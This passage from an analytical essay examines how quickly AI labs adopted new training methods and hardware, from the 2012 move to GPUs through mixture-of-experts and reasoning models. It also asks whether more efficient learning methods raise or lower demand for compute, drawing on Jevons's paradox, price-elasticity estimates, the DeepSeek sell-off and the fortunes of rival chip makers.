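| In use at most leading laboratories | January 2025, or May 2024 if GPT-4 counts | December 2024 (including previews) |

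MoE took about 33 years to go from an idea to its first use in a leading product, and reasoning training took about two and a half. Much of the MoE delay reflects the limited computing power available in 1991. The delay from the 2020 translation model was three years and eight months, or two years and nine months if GPT-4 was an MoE.

How long labs took to copy a new method depends on whether the time is measured from a competitor's product or from a research paper. Most of OpenAI's rivals in reasoning training took between ten weeks and five and a half months to follow its product. Alibaba released an MoE flagship 11 months after Gemini 1.5, and Meta released one after nearly 14 months, though neither was necessarily reacting to Google. Rivals were much slower to act on research, such as the tenfold saving from MoE that Google published in 2020.

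Scott Alexander's "few months of confusion" therefore seems plausible after a rival has released a clearly better product, but too optimistic when there is only a promising paper. The delay between paper and adoption might be shorter now. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few customers were paying for language models, so a laboratory risked little by ignoring a more efficient design. The 2020 result also covered only translation, so laboratories had reason to doubt that it would carry over to general-purpose models.

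### Why neither case tests a brain-like method well

Reasoning training and MoE are both compatible with the existing transformer. A reasoning model is a transformer that learned from text through backpropagation and then had further training, so laboratories could add reasoning training to models they had already paid to train. DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the “o1” series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024) reports that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called o1 "the new paradigm in these models," but the change was much smaller than "paradigm" suggests. MoE changes one part of each layer it is used in, and *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) notes that Llama 4 made its gains "without altering the core architecture." A brain-like algorithm might force laboratories to discard their existing models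 even if it ran well on their chips.

Both techniques also made large clusters more useful, so laboratories could adopt them without making their chips less valuable. MoE lets an owner train a better model on the same machines, and its need for memory and fast links favors laboratories that have many connected chips. Reasoning models generate far more text. In the testing firm Artificial Analysis's standard tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 160 million tokens with reasoning on and 7.4 million with it off. According to Epoch AI's review of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expected their growing use of reinforcement learning to reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within a year or two.

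Both cases are also successes, and looking only at techniques that leading laboratories adopted makes adoption seem easier than it is. A method that ran badly on GPUs would have had much less chance of producing the kind of large-scale result that made rivals pay attention.

A fair test of whether sunk capital slows adoption would need a method that both its inventors and independent researchers found clearly better. Incumbents would also have to give something up to adopt it, such as most of their accelerators or their trained models. The best evidence would come from comparing firms that faced the same prices but owned different amounts of unsuitable equipment, as Buzacott did with Ontario's steelmakers. If firms with many recent GPUs kept ordering more while otherwise similar firms switched, sunk capital or the habits that come with it would be a likely cause. If all firms delayed equally,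 that would suggest doubts about the method or a shortage of suitable chips.

The closest recent case is the partial replacement of attention. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. In most of their layers, some newer models replace it with a fixed-size memory that they update with each token. In one version, Gated DeltaNet, the model looks up what its memory already holds for the current token and corrects the error. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published the method in December 2024. Alibaba used it in three-quarters of the layers of Qwen3-Next nine months later, and then in Qwen 3.5. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine attention with Mamba, a different recurrent design.

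This goes further than MoE because it removes much of what defines a transformer. A memory that changes with experience is also slightly closer to how the brain works. But the changes last only while the model is reading a given text, and the weights are still trained by backpropagation. Researchers had found a way to compute the memory updates for many tokens at once as matrix multiplications, so Alibaba could train its models on GPUs.

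The Chinese company MiniMax used a form of attention that needs less compute in most layers of its M1 model in June 2025, then returned to full attention for M2 that October. It said that such forms of attention had shown weaknesses in complex reasoning at larger scales and that the software for them was less mature. MiniMax could switch back without replacing any chips. This would have been much harder for a lab that had ordered special hardware for M1's design, which is a good reason to wait for large-scale results before buying chips for a method that existing hardware doesn't suit.

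## The move from CPU clusters to GPUs around 2012

AI companies last had to change chips to use a better learning method in the early 2010s. Deep neural networks, which have many layers of weights, began to beat older methods at recognizing speech and images. They trained much faster on graphics processors (GPUs) than on the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that filled data centers. Most researchers took up GPU training several years after it became practical.

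### Why graphics processors were faster

A CPU has a few fast cores and uses much of its area for control circuits and small, fast memories, so it can run almost any program well. A GPU has many simple cores that apply the same instructions to different data. This design suits games because a GPU can compute the colors of millions of pixels largely independently. It also suits neural networks because they use matrix multiplication, which consists of many independent sums.

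At first, researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations, for instance by storing a matrix as an image and "drawing" the answer. A Microsoft team trained small image-recognition networks on a GPU in 2006 and made them three to four times faster. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general parallel programs for its GPUs in a version of C.

Writing fast GPU programs was still difficult. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found that multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent and moving data to and from the card took the rest. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and transferred examples to it in large batches.

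A gaming GPU with 240 cores trained deep belief networks (which learn one layer at a time from unlabeled data) 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU. Training the largest network, with 45 million weights, on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. Sparse coding, a second method, ran 5 to 15 times faster on the GPU.

The figure of 72 probably exaggerates the difference between the chips. On a network with 4 million weights, the GPU was only 16 times faster than the CPU. On the one with 45 million, the GPU took about nine times as long as it had on the smaller network, roughly in line with the number of weights, but the CPU took 42 times as long. Much of the extra speed-up therefore came from the CPU program becoming less efficient. In 2010, Intel researchers reported that the same GPU model was only 2.5 times faster on average than one of Intel's newer quad-core CPUs across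 14 kinds of calculation, when programmers optimized the code for both. Intel had an obvious interest in that result, but a researcher who read it could reasonably have doubted that GPUs were worth the trouble.

### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's 12 GPUs

Google's best-known early neural network ran entirely on CPUs. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes how it was trained on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Some of its units learned to respond to human faces, and others to cats. Google divided each copy among 169 machines, trained five copies on different parts of the data, and wrote a program called DistBelief to coordinate the machines.

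A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a similar network at Stanford on gaming GPUs (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). The team included an Nvidia researcher and Andrew Ng, who had also worked on Google's network.

| | Google, 2012 | Stanford, 3 machines | Stanford, 16 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1 billion | 11 billion |
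| Training time | 3 days | "a couple of days" | About 3 days |
| Reported hardware cost | About $1 million | About $20,000 | None given |

The cost figures come from The Register (2013), which credits Wired and appears to apply the $20,000 to the 16-machine system. That can't be right, because that system's 64 graphics cards alone would have cost about $32,000 at their list price of $499. The $20,000 fits the three-machine version better. The $1 million for Google's system also looks low, since it implies only $1,000 per 16-core server.

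The purchase price overstates what the experiment cost Google, because its servers did other work before and afterward. If a server lasted three years, a three-day run used about 0.3 percent of its life, or about $2,700 of a $1 million system. A two-day run on Stanford's $20,000 system would have used less than $40 of hardware, if the team kept it busy for three years. GPUs were far cheaper by either measure, but a cost of $2,700 gave Google little reason to rebuild its data centers.

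More weights did not produce better results. The best face-detecting unit in a Stanford network with 1.8 billion weights was right 88 percent of the time, while the best in the 11-billion-weight network was right 86.5 percent of the time. The best unit in Google's network was right 82 percent of the time on a similar test. Coates and his co-authors had made very large networks cheap to train, but no one yet knew how to make good use of them.

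They also had to change how the machines were connected and how the neural network was structured. Copying a gigabyte of weights between machines over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image. They therefore used InfiniBand, a much faster kind of network common in supercomputers. Their first program reached less than a third of the GPU's top speed because each unit in the neural network took its input from a different patch of the image. They fixed this by having groups of units share a patch, which turned the work into dense matrix multiplications that suited the GPU.

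In Google's data centers, Ng had more computers than he needed, but with 1,000 in use at once, one broke down nearly every day and slowed the calculation, according to *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That’ll Supercharge AI* (2015).

### AlexNet

The 2012 ImageNet contest changed most researchers' minds. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labeled examples. A program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. The University of Toronto's entry, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used older methods.

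Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each when new. The network did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky put half on each. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on extra images. A single network trained without the extra images had an error rate of 18.2 percent, so averaging and the extra images explain only a small part of the margin over the runner-up.

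AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with a billion in Google's network. AlexNet's success depended on labeled data and a well-chosen design as well as on GPUs.

### How the large companies responded

Companies competed to hire the inventors before they bought many chips. In December 2012, about two months after the contest, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the start-up DeepMind bid for the three researchers' new company. Google won the auction at $44 million, as Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021).

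Google bought standard GPUs for training in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Metz describes a later order of about 40,000 GPUs for $130 million. He also reports that Krizhevsky found only CPUs available when he arrived at Google, so he bought a GPU machine from a local shop and ran it in a closet.

CPUs were poorly suited to deep learning, but a company with enough of them could still win the ImageNet contest in 2014. Google did so with GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) trained the network only on CPUs, but estimated in *Going deeper with convolutions* that a few high-end GPUs could have done it within a week. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) later reproduced the network in 21 days on one GPU and 23.4 hours on 32.

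GoogLeNet's design may also reflect the machines Google developed it on. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014) called the network "very CPU-friendly." GoogLeNet needed about twice as many operations as that paper's own model but took nearly eight times as long on a GPU.

Google's designers were partly following a principle from neuroscience, that neurons which fire together become connected, which suggested a network with sparse, irregular connections. They decided against building one because fetching scattered numbers was so slow that even a 100-fold cut in arithmetic would not have made it worthwhile. Instead, they approximated it with small dense blocks.

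Other companies followed at different speeds:

- **Baidu** opened a deep learning institute in 2013 and hired Ng in 2014. By January 2015, it had a cluster of 144 GPUs called Minwa.
- **Microsoft's** speech researchers were using GPUs by about 2010, yet in 2014 another of its teams presented Project Adam, a large image-recognition system that ran on CPUs. Microsoft began renting GPUs to cloud customers generally in December 2016.
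- **Facebook** started its AI laboratory in December 2013. Two years later, it announced a server design with eight GPUs and said it was more than tripling its investment in them.

The companies started bidding for the people after two months, Google began buying GPUs after about a year, and the others took two to four years to build or offer them on a large scale.

### Why Google designed its own chip

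Google's engineers had discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in their data centers since 2006. They decided against it because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare CPUs, and, as Jouppi and colleagues put it, "it's hard to improve on free." This is an extreme case of the replacement rule, because the spare CPUs were already paid for and had little other use.

In 2013, Google projected that its computing needs would double if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognized the speech. Its spare capacity could not cover this, so it had to buy either new CPUs or something better. Google started an urgent project to build a chip for running trained networks, aiming to do ten times as much work per dollar as a GPU.

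Google designed, built and installed the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months. Its core was a grid of 65,536 8-bit multipliers. It ran Google's own programs about 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs in the same data centers, with 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The GPU in this comparison was the K80, which Nvidia had not designed specifically for running neural networks.

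The team saved time by keeping the chip simple. It fitted into existing servers and took instructions from their CPUs, so Google did not have to replace the servers. The designers also left out support for sparse matrices because it would have delayed the chip. The first TPU could not train networks, and Google did not announce one that could until 2017.

### What delayed GPU training

Sunk capital explains very little of the delay in moving to GPUs before 2012. A university group that preferred CPUs had almost nothing to write off if it switched. Switching was also cheap, since a graphics card cost a few hundred dollars and, from November 2010, Amazon rented machines with two GPUs for $2.10 an hour.

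The skills required were a bigger obstacle. Researchers had to write their own GPU programs, and code that worked well on one generation of cards could be slow on the next. Nvidia did not release cuDNN, its standard library of neural network routines, until 2014. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Hemant Shukla (2025), who promoted GPUs for scientific simulations, recalls that "the establishment was skeptical" in 2007 and that it took seven years of gradual proof to change this. His account may be biased by his advocacy and concerns a different field, but neural network researchers met similar doubts.

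Most of their colleagues also had little reason to want faster neural networks. Other methods did as well or better on the small datasets common then, and the larger ImageNet dataset appeared only in 2009. The networks that Raina and his co-authors found in earlier papers had fewer than 4 million weights. Researchers kept networks small partly because training was slow, so nobody saw what larger ones could do, and there was little demand for the hardware needed to train them.

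In 2011, a Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber used GPUs to train networks that recognized German traffic signs more accurately than people did (99.5 percent against 98.8). But recognizing traffic signs was a narrow problem, and many computer vision researchers changed their methods only after AlexNet won a contest they considered hard.

### What the shift means for the three views

If capital entrenches a paradigm, this history is better evidence that it does so through a hardware lottery than through firms protecting their assets. Google's thousand machines were worth perhaps 0.03 percent of the $3.3 billion it invested in 2012, and they could go back to running searches the next day. A company whose GPUs no longer suited the best learning method would have no comparable use for most of them. The shift therefore cannot show how a firm behaves when changing methods would mean a large write-off.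 It does show that existing equipment can slow a change even when a firm has little to write off, since Google's spare CPUs made special chips look unnecessary for seven years.

This case gives more reason to expect quick adoption, because Google moved within months of seeing a clear result and did not wait for its CPUs to wear out. But Nvidia was already making GPUs in large numbers for gamers, who had in effect paid for their development. A brain-like method that needed an entirely new chip might have no such supplier. Judging by the TPU, a determined company could get a simple chip into service in 15 months, faster than the two to three years Hooker estimates, though a chip for training would probably take longer.

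AlexNet also gives some support to the view that capital hardly matters, because three academics with about $1,000 of graphics cards beat far richer rivals. But within a few months they joined a company that could supply more data and more chips, and they gained a great deal by doing so because deep networks kept improving with both.

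## Whether more efficient learning raises or lowers demand for compute

GPUs made neural networks far cheaper to train, yet companies now spend much more on training hardware than they did in 2012. A brain-like method that cut the cost again might lead them to use more compute, or it might leave large clusters underused. The outcome depends mainly on how much more AI people would buy at a lower price.

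### Jevons's argument about coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain use up its coal faster. Scottish ironworks had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown more than 30-fold. Railways and shipbuilding would have needed more iron in any case, so efficiency was probably not the only cause.

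Economists now call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. Suppose a driver buys a car that needs half as much fuel per mile, then drives 20 percent farther. Fuel use falls by 40 percent instead of 50, so the rebound cancels a fifth of the expected saving. In Jevons's paradox, the rebound exceeds 100 percent and total use rises. Epoch AI points out that most studies of modern energy use find a rebound below 100 percent, but that more efficient use of water has often increased consumption. Because the effect differs so much between markets, the history of coal use is a poor guide to how efficiency will affect demand for AI compute.

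### When cheaper tasks increase the use of compute

The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a new method divides the compute needed for each task by *g*, and the price of a task falls by the same factor. If the elasticity stays constant, people buy g^e times as many tasks (g to the power e). Each task needs only 1/g as much compute, so

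compute used, compared with before = g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1)

Compute use rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. If the hourly price of a chip stays the same, spending on compute changes in proportion to use.

| Elasticity | Tasks bought, g = 10 | Compute used, g = 10 | Tasks bought, g = 1,000 | Compute used, g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times | 250 times | 0.25 times |
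| 1.1 | 13 times | 1.26 times | 2,000 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 32,000 times | 32 times |

The elasticity is unlikely to stay constant while the price falls a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 1.1, customers would have to find 2,000 times as many tasks worth paying for, and they would probably start with the most valuable ones. If the elasticity were 1.5 for the first tenfold fall in price and 0.8 for the remaining hundredfold, compute use would first triple, then drop to 1.26 times its original level. The elasticity could also rise, for example when AI became cheaper than people at a common kind of work.

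The formula also holds only if compute is the whole cost of a task. If compute is half the cost and the rest pays an employee to set up the task and check the result, cutting compute use to a tenth lowers the total cost by only 45 percent. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy only about 2.5 times as many tasks, and total compute use would fall by three-quarters. A method that needed less checking could therefore lead to more demand for compute than one that was only cheaper to run.

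### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

In January 2025, investors had to judge how an efficiency gain would affect chip sales. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It released another model, R1, on January 20, and within a week the company's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

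Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied on social media: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that people would use far more AI as it became more efficient and easier to get. He had an interest in reassuring investors, because Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that financial year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, August–October quarter | $35.1 billion | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
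| Of which data centers | $30.8 billion | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, full year | about $250 billion | $410 billion | $720–740 billion (planned) |

The revenue figures come from NVIDIA (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The 2024 capex figure follows from Fitzgerald's remark that capex in the third quarter of 2026 alone equaled 84 percent of the 2024 total.

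The investors who expected chip sales to fall were wrong, at least for the next two years. Nadella's explanation is harder to confirm, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent if DeepSeek had never released its models. The large companies had already planned to expand. R1 also helped popularize reasoning, which uses far more compute per answer, so its release did more than make existing answers cheaper. Higher prices also account for some of the increase in capex. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to more expensive memory and other components, according to *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* in Tom's Hardware.

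DeepSeek's roughly tenfold saving over Llama 3.1 was also small compared with what some people expect from a brain-like method. Efficiency usually improves threefold a year, so a tenfold saving equals about two years of ordinary progress, while a thousandfold saving would equal more than six years in a single step.

### Why better algorithms can increase spending

Shortly after the sell-off, Epoch AI published *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, which gives two reasons the investors' reasoning could fail. One is the "performance effect," in which a better algorithm makes a large training run a more attractive investment because the run produces a more capable model. The other is the "substitution effect," in which customers use cheaper, better AI in place of other things they pay for, including human work.

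Some efficiency gains have a much stronger performance effect than others. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's more compact attention and its changes to mixture-of-experts routing to help even the largest models, which would encourage labs to train bigger ones. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, mostly has an "access effect." It lets more people use an existing ability but does little to improve the best models.

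Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms steadily became more efficient. This refutes the idea that better algorithms always reduce spending. But it does not prove that better algorithms caused the growth, since better chips, more data and investors' expectations also encouraged it.

The history of ordinary computers suggests that such growth can end. After inflation, the cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of GDP in 2000, then fell to about 0.6 percent when Epoch AI was writing, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that markets became saturated, as happened with cell phones, because a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one. Once nearly everyone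 has a good chatbot, a method that halves the compute a chatbot needs may also halve the compute in use.

Epoch AI thinks AI could escape this limit by doing work that people do now. Wages and other pay make up about 60 percent of US GDP, roughly 100 times the share spent on computers. The argument therefore depends on AI replacing a lot of human labor, which greater efficiency alone does not guarantee.

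Besides lowering the price of today's tasks, a better learning method might do jobs that language models cannot. Customers would then want more AI at every price, and the formula would understate demand. At an elasticity of 0.8, a thousandfold saving cuts compute use to a quarter, so demand would have to be four times as large at every price to keep the same amount of compute in use. A method that could work reliably without supervision could plausibly raise demand that much, but one that only made chatbots cheaper probably would not.

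### How strongly buyers have responded to lower prices

Economists have begun to estimate the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared each host's daily sales and prices, allowing for differences between hosts and for changes in each model's popularity. In 32,539 daily observations, a 1 percent lower price went with about 1.11 percent more tokens. A comparison that ignored differences in quality gave 0.55 percent more, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular.

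An elasticity of 1.11 would just satisfy Jevons's condition, but the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Over that range, a tenfold saving could halve compute use or more than triple it.

The estimate also includes switching between hosts, which doesn't change total demand for AI. A customer who moves to a cheaper host raises that host's sales without using any more AI, and OpenRouter's software makes some of these switches automatically. Demirer and his co-authors therefore expect the elasticity of total demand to be substantially smaller, and they see "limited scope" for Jevons's paradox in the short run. They do not rule it out over longer periods, because firms need time to find uses for AI and reorganize their work around it.

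Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data and got an elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10, depending on a hard-to-check assumption about the size of the potential market. At 0.78, a tenfold saving would reduce compute use by 40 percent, while at 1.10 the same saving would increase it by 26 percent.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a revised version of the first study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and its abstract no longer mentions elasticity. According to a passage quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms respond to falling prices by buying better models. Over 2025, the token-weighted median score of the models customers used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an intelligence index, while the average price per token stayed fairly stable. A customer who moves to a more capable model may use more compute even without sending more requests.

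In the summer of 2026, OpenRouter offered half-price access to two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, for 19 days. Three days into the offer, OpenAI cut its own price for Luna by 80 percent and for Terra by 20 percent. For the rest of the offer, OpenRouter customers therefore paid 90 percent less for Luna and 60 percent less for Terra than before the offer began. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* presents OpenAI's cuts as passing on savings from more efficient software.

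OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold with the discounts. Use of Sol, a more powerful OpenAI model that was not discounted, rose only 11 percent. Customers must have spent more on both discounted models. For Luna, 13.8 times the tokens at a tenth of the price comes to 1.38 times the revenue. But about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. The discounts are therefore good evidence that developers switch to cheaper models, but much weaker evidence that they use more AI overall.

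OpenRouter also reports that daily use of the two models was 38 percent higher in the six days after the offer than during it. This is weak evidence of a lasting response, because OpenAI's own price cuts were still in force and Luna cost a fifth of its original price. OpenRouter attributed the higher use mostly to a few very large customers. The models were also less than three weeks old when the offer began, so their use would probably have grown anyway.

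**Spending by companies.** Ramp, which processes business payments, can track firms' total spending on AI. Its data initially seemed to support Jevons. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, reported that token prices had fallen 40 percent since the end of June. In July, spending per employee rose 49 percent among the 1 percent of firms that used AI most heavily, but only 9 percent at the median firm.

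A month later, the evidence looked weaker. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported from newer Ramp data that the heaviest users cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Frontier models' share of use also fell, from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September, as firms steered employees toward cheaper models. Spending by the heaviest users was still about a third higher than in June, but two months is too short a period to separate the effect of prices from the effects of new products and tighter budgets.

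These results do not support a confident forecast in either direction. The elasticity may be close to one, and small changes in the estimate make a large difference to predicted demand when costs fall a thousandfold.

### Whether the existing chips are already too few

A drop in demand would hurt owners less if customers already wanted more compute than they could get. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens that chips can produce with the number that people seem to want. It estimates how fast Kimi K2.6, a large open model, could run on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which then made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

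| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (long coding session) | 0.5 billion |

If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 0.2 billion and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily supply that many for short requests but might supply far too few for the longest ones. Epoch AI also estimates that capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed is growing about tenfold.

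If those rates continued, demand would grow about threefold a year relative to capacity. If a compatible method suddenly made every chip ten times as productive, demand would catch up in a little over two years, even if lower prices attracted no extra customers. After a thousandfold improvement, catching up would take more than six years, longer than the planned life of many servers. Tenfold annual growth is very unlikely to last that long, since it would mean a millionfold increase in six years.

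Epoch AI warns that its demand figures are rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and part of the growth may come from smaller models and lower prices. A general shortage would raise prices, but the average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to Roytburg. Epoch AI had expected a crunch to make large models more expensive, but it had also predicted that customers would switch to smaller ones, and some of the fall came from that switch.

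Companies that sell compute say they are short of it. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in the summer of 2026 that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year, and probably not in 2027. Rental prices are better evidence, because such statements also help Amazon justify its capital spending, and they point to a milder shortage. Flight reports that one measure of H100 rents fell 41 percent between May and June, then rose 20 percent from its low by mid-August.

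### Training and running models

All the elasticity estimates concern running models, because that is what customers pay for, so they don't apply to training. Suppose a laboratory with 100,000 chips adopts a training method that is ten times as efficient. It could train a model as good as its current one on 10,000 chips, or use all 100,000 and get the equivalent of a million chips with the old method. A laboratory that only wants to match an existing model will use less compute, but one competing to have the best model will probably use every chip, as long as the extra compute still improves the result.

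The price of a given level of language-model ability has fallen sharply, but using the most capable model has remained expensive over the same period. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021, and three years later models of similar ability cost six cents, according to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that larger models and longer reasoning have offset the falling price of performance, and sometimes more than offset it.

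A brain-like method might break this pattern if it stopped improving with scale. Laboratories could then reach the best available performance on a small cluster and would have no reason to train on a larger one. If the method kept improving with scale, the performance effect would apply, and the first laboratories to adopt it might want even more chips.

If training work disappeared entirely, the world's data centers would still have other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and running models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Those laboratories and the companies that rent clusters to them would bear most of the loss.

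### What owners would gain in each case

The formula for compute use assumes that firms can add or remove chips, but in the short run the number of chips is fixed, so rents have to adjust. Suppose a new method makes each chip *g* times as productive and owners keep every chip busy. They then have *g* times as many tasks to sell. To find enough buyers, they must divide the price of a task by g^(1/e). The earnings from an hour on a chip therefore change by

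g ÷ g^(1/e) = g^(1 − 1/e)

| Elasticity | Chip rent, g = 10 | Chip rent, g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 times | 0.18 times |
| 1.1 | 1.23 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 | 2.2 times | 10 times |

With a compatible method, owners as a group would gain if the elasticity of demand were above one, or if the method could do enough new kinds of work. Otherwise, they could be worse off than if no one had found the method, even though their chips ran it perfectly. At an elasticity of 0.8, a tenfold improvement would cut an H100's rent from $2.74 an hour to about $1.54. Each owner would still have to adopt the method, because one that refused would sell a tenth as much output as the others at the same low price. A thousandfold improvement would cut the rent to about 49 cents an hour, not much more than the 40 cents an hour it costs to run an older A100.

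With an **ill-fitting method**, high demand for AI would protect installed GPUs only while suitable chips were scarce. If new chips could do the same tasks for a tenth of the price and manufacturers could supply as many as customers wanted, the owner of an H100 running the old method would also have to charge a tenth as much. That would be about 27 cents an hour, which would probably not cover the GPU's electricity and upkeep. Even a hundredfold increase in the number of tasks would not help the owner, because the new chips would do the extra work. The owner could still benefit from the site and its power supply, which the new chips would need.

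With a low-compute method, the value of large clusters would depend on running the finished systems. If Byrnes is right about the brain's compute needs, one H100 could run about ten human-level AIs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which was 10–15 percent of the world's compute. The world therefore had enough compute for about 110–170 million such AIs, equal to only 3–5 percent of the world's workers, unless memory was a tighter limit. At $2.74 an hour per H100, each AI would cost about 27 cents an hour, and employers might well want more of them than the chips could run.

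The companies that owned the chips would gain most from such a shortage, and they are not always the ones that train the models. If thousands of groups could train a competitive system, they would probably push its price down toward the cost of running it. Amazon could then earn more from its data centers while a laboratory that rented them lost much of its advantage. If the systems also became a thousand times cheaper to run, or ran best on other hardware, Amazon's existing GPUs could lose their value too.

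## What happened to companies that bet on other chips and architectures

Several companies have tried to build better AI hardware than GPUs, and others have looked for alternatives to today's pretraining. Most of them have failed, changed their plans or not yet sold much. This may be because existing machines favor the scaling paradigm. But the alternatives may also have been no better, and new chip companies often fail whatever they make.

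### Different chips for mainstream models

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the hardware must fetch every active weight from memory. GPUs keep most weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Graphcore, Cerebras and Groq put much more memory on the processor itself, where fetching is far faster but space is scarce.

The British company Graphcore sold a chip with 900 megabytes of built-in memory and 1,472 cores, each able to run a different program. The design suited irregular calculations, but Graphcore planned it before language models became so large. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, would need the built-in memory of 16 chips. Customers also had to adapt programs written for Nvidia's software. Graphcore raised about $700 million and was valued at $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it had only $2.7 million in revenue and lost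 $205 million. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, and has kept it as a chip designer.

Cerebras has done better. It makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer the size of a dinner plate, which gives the processor 44 gigabytes of built-in memory. It first promoted the chip mainly for training, then in 2024 began selling fast access to finished models. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* reports that Cerebras expected revenue of $940–960 million in 2026 and had $26.1 billion of contracted work, supported by a deal with OpenAI. Its cloud now uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts, whose tokens can go through the model together.

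The company is still small, with third-quarter revenue of $231 million, or 0.2 percent of Nvidia's in its nearest quarter. Two customers provided about 72 percent of that revenue, and the company's gross margin halved to 20 percent as it expanded production, according to onvista's *Cerebras* (2026). Before the results, its shares had fallen 47 percent from their price at the May stock-market launch.

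Groq, which former members of Google's TPU team founded in 2016, made chips only for running trained models. *Jensen Groks Groq* (Babbage, 2025) explains that each chip has so little memory that a model usually needs hundreds of them, but that they answer an individual user much faster than GPUs do for a given cost. On December 24, 2025, Nvidia confirmed a deal, reportedly worth $20 billion, for a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology. It also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff. The reported price was nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier.

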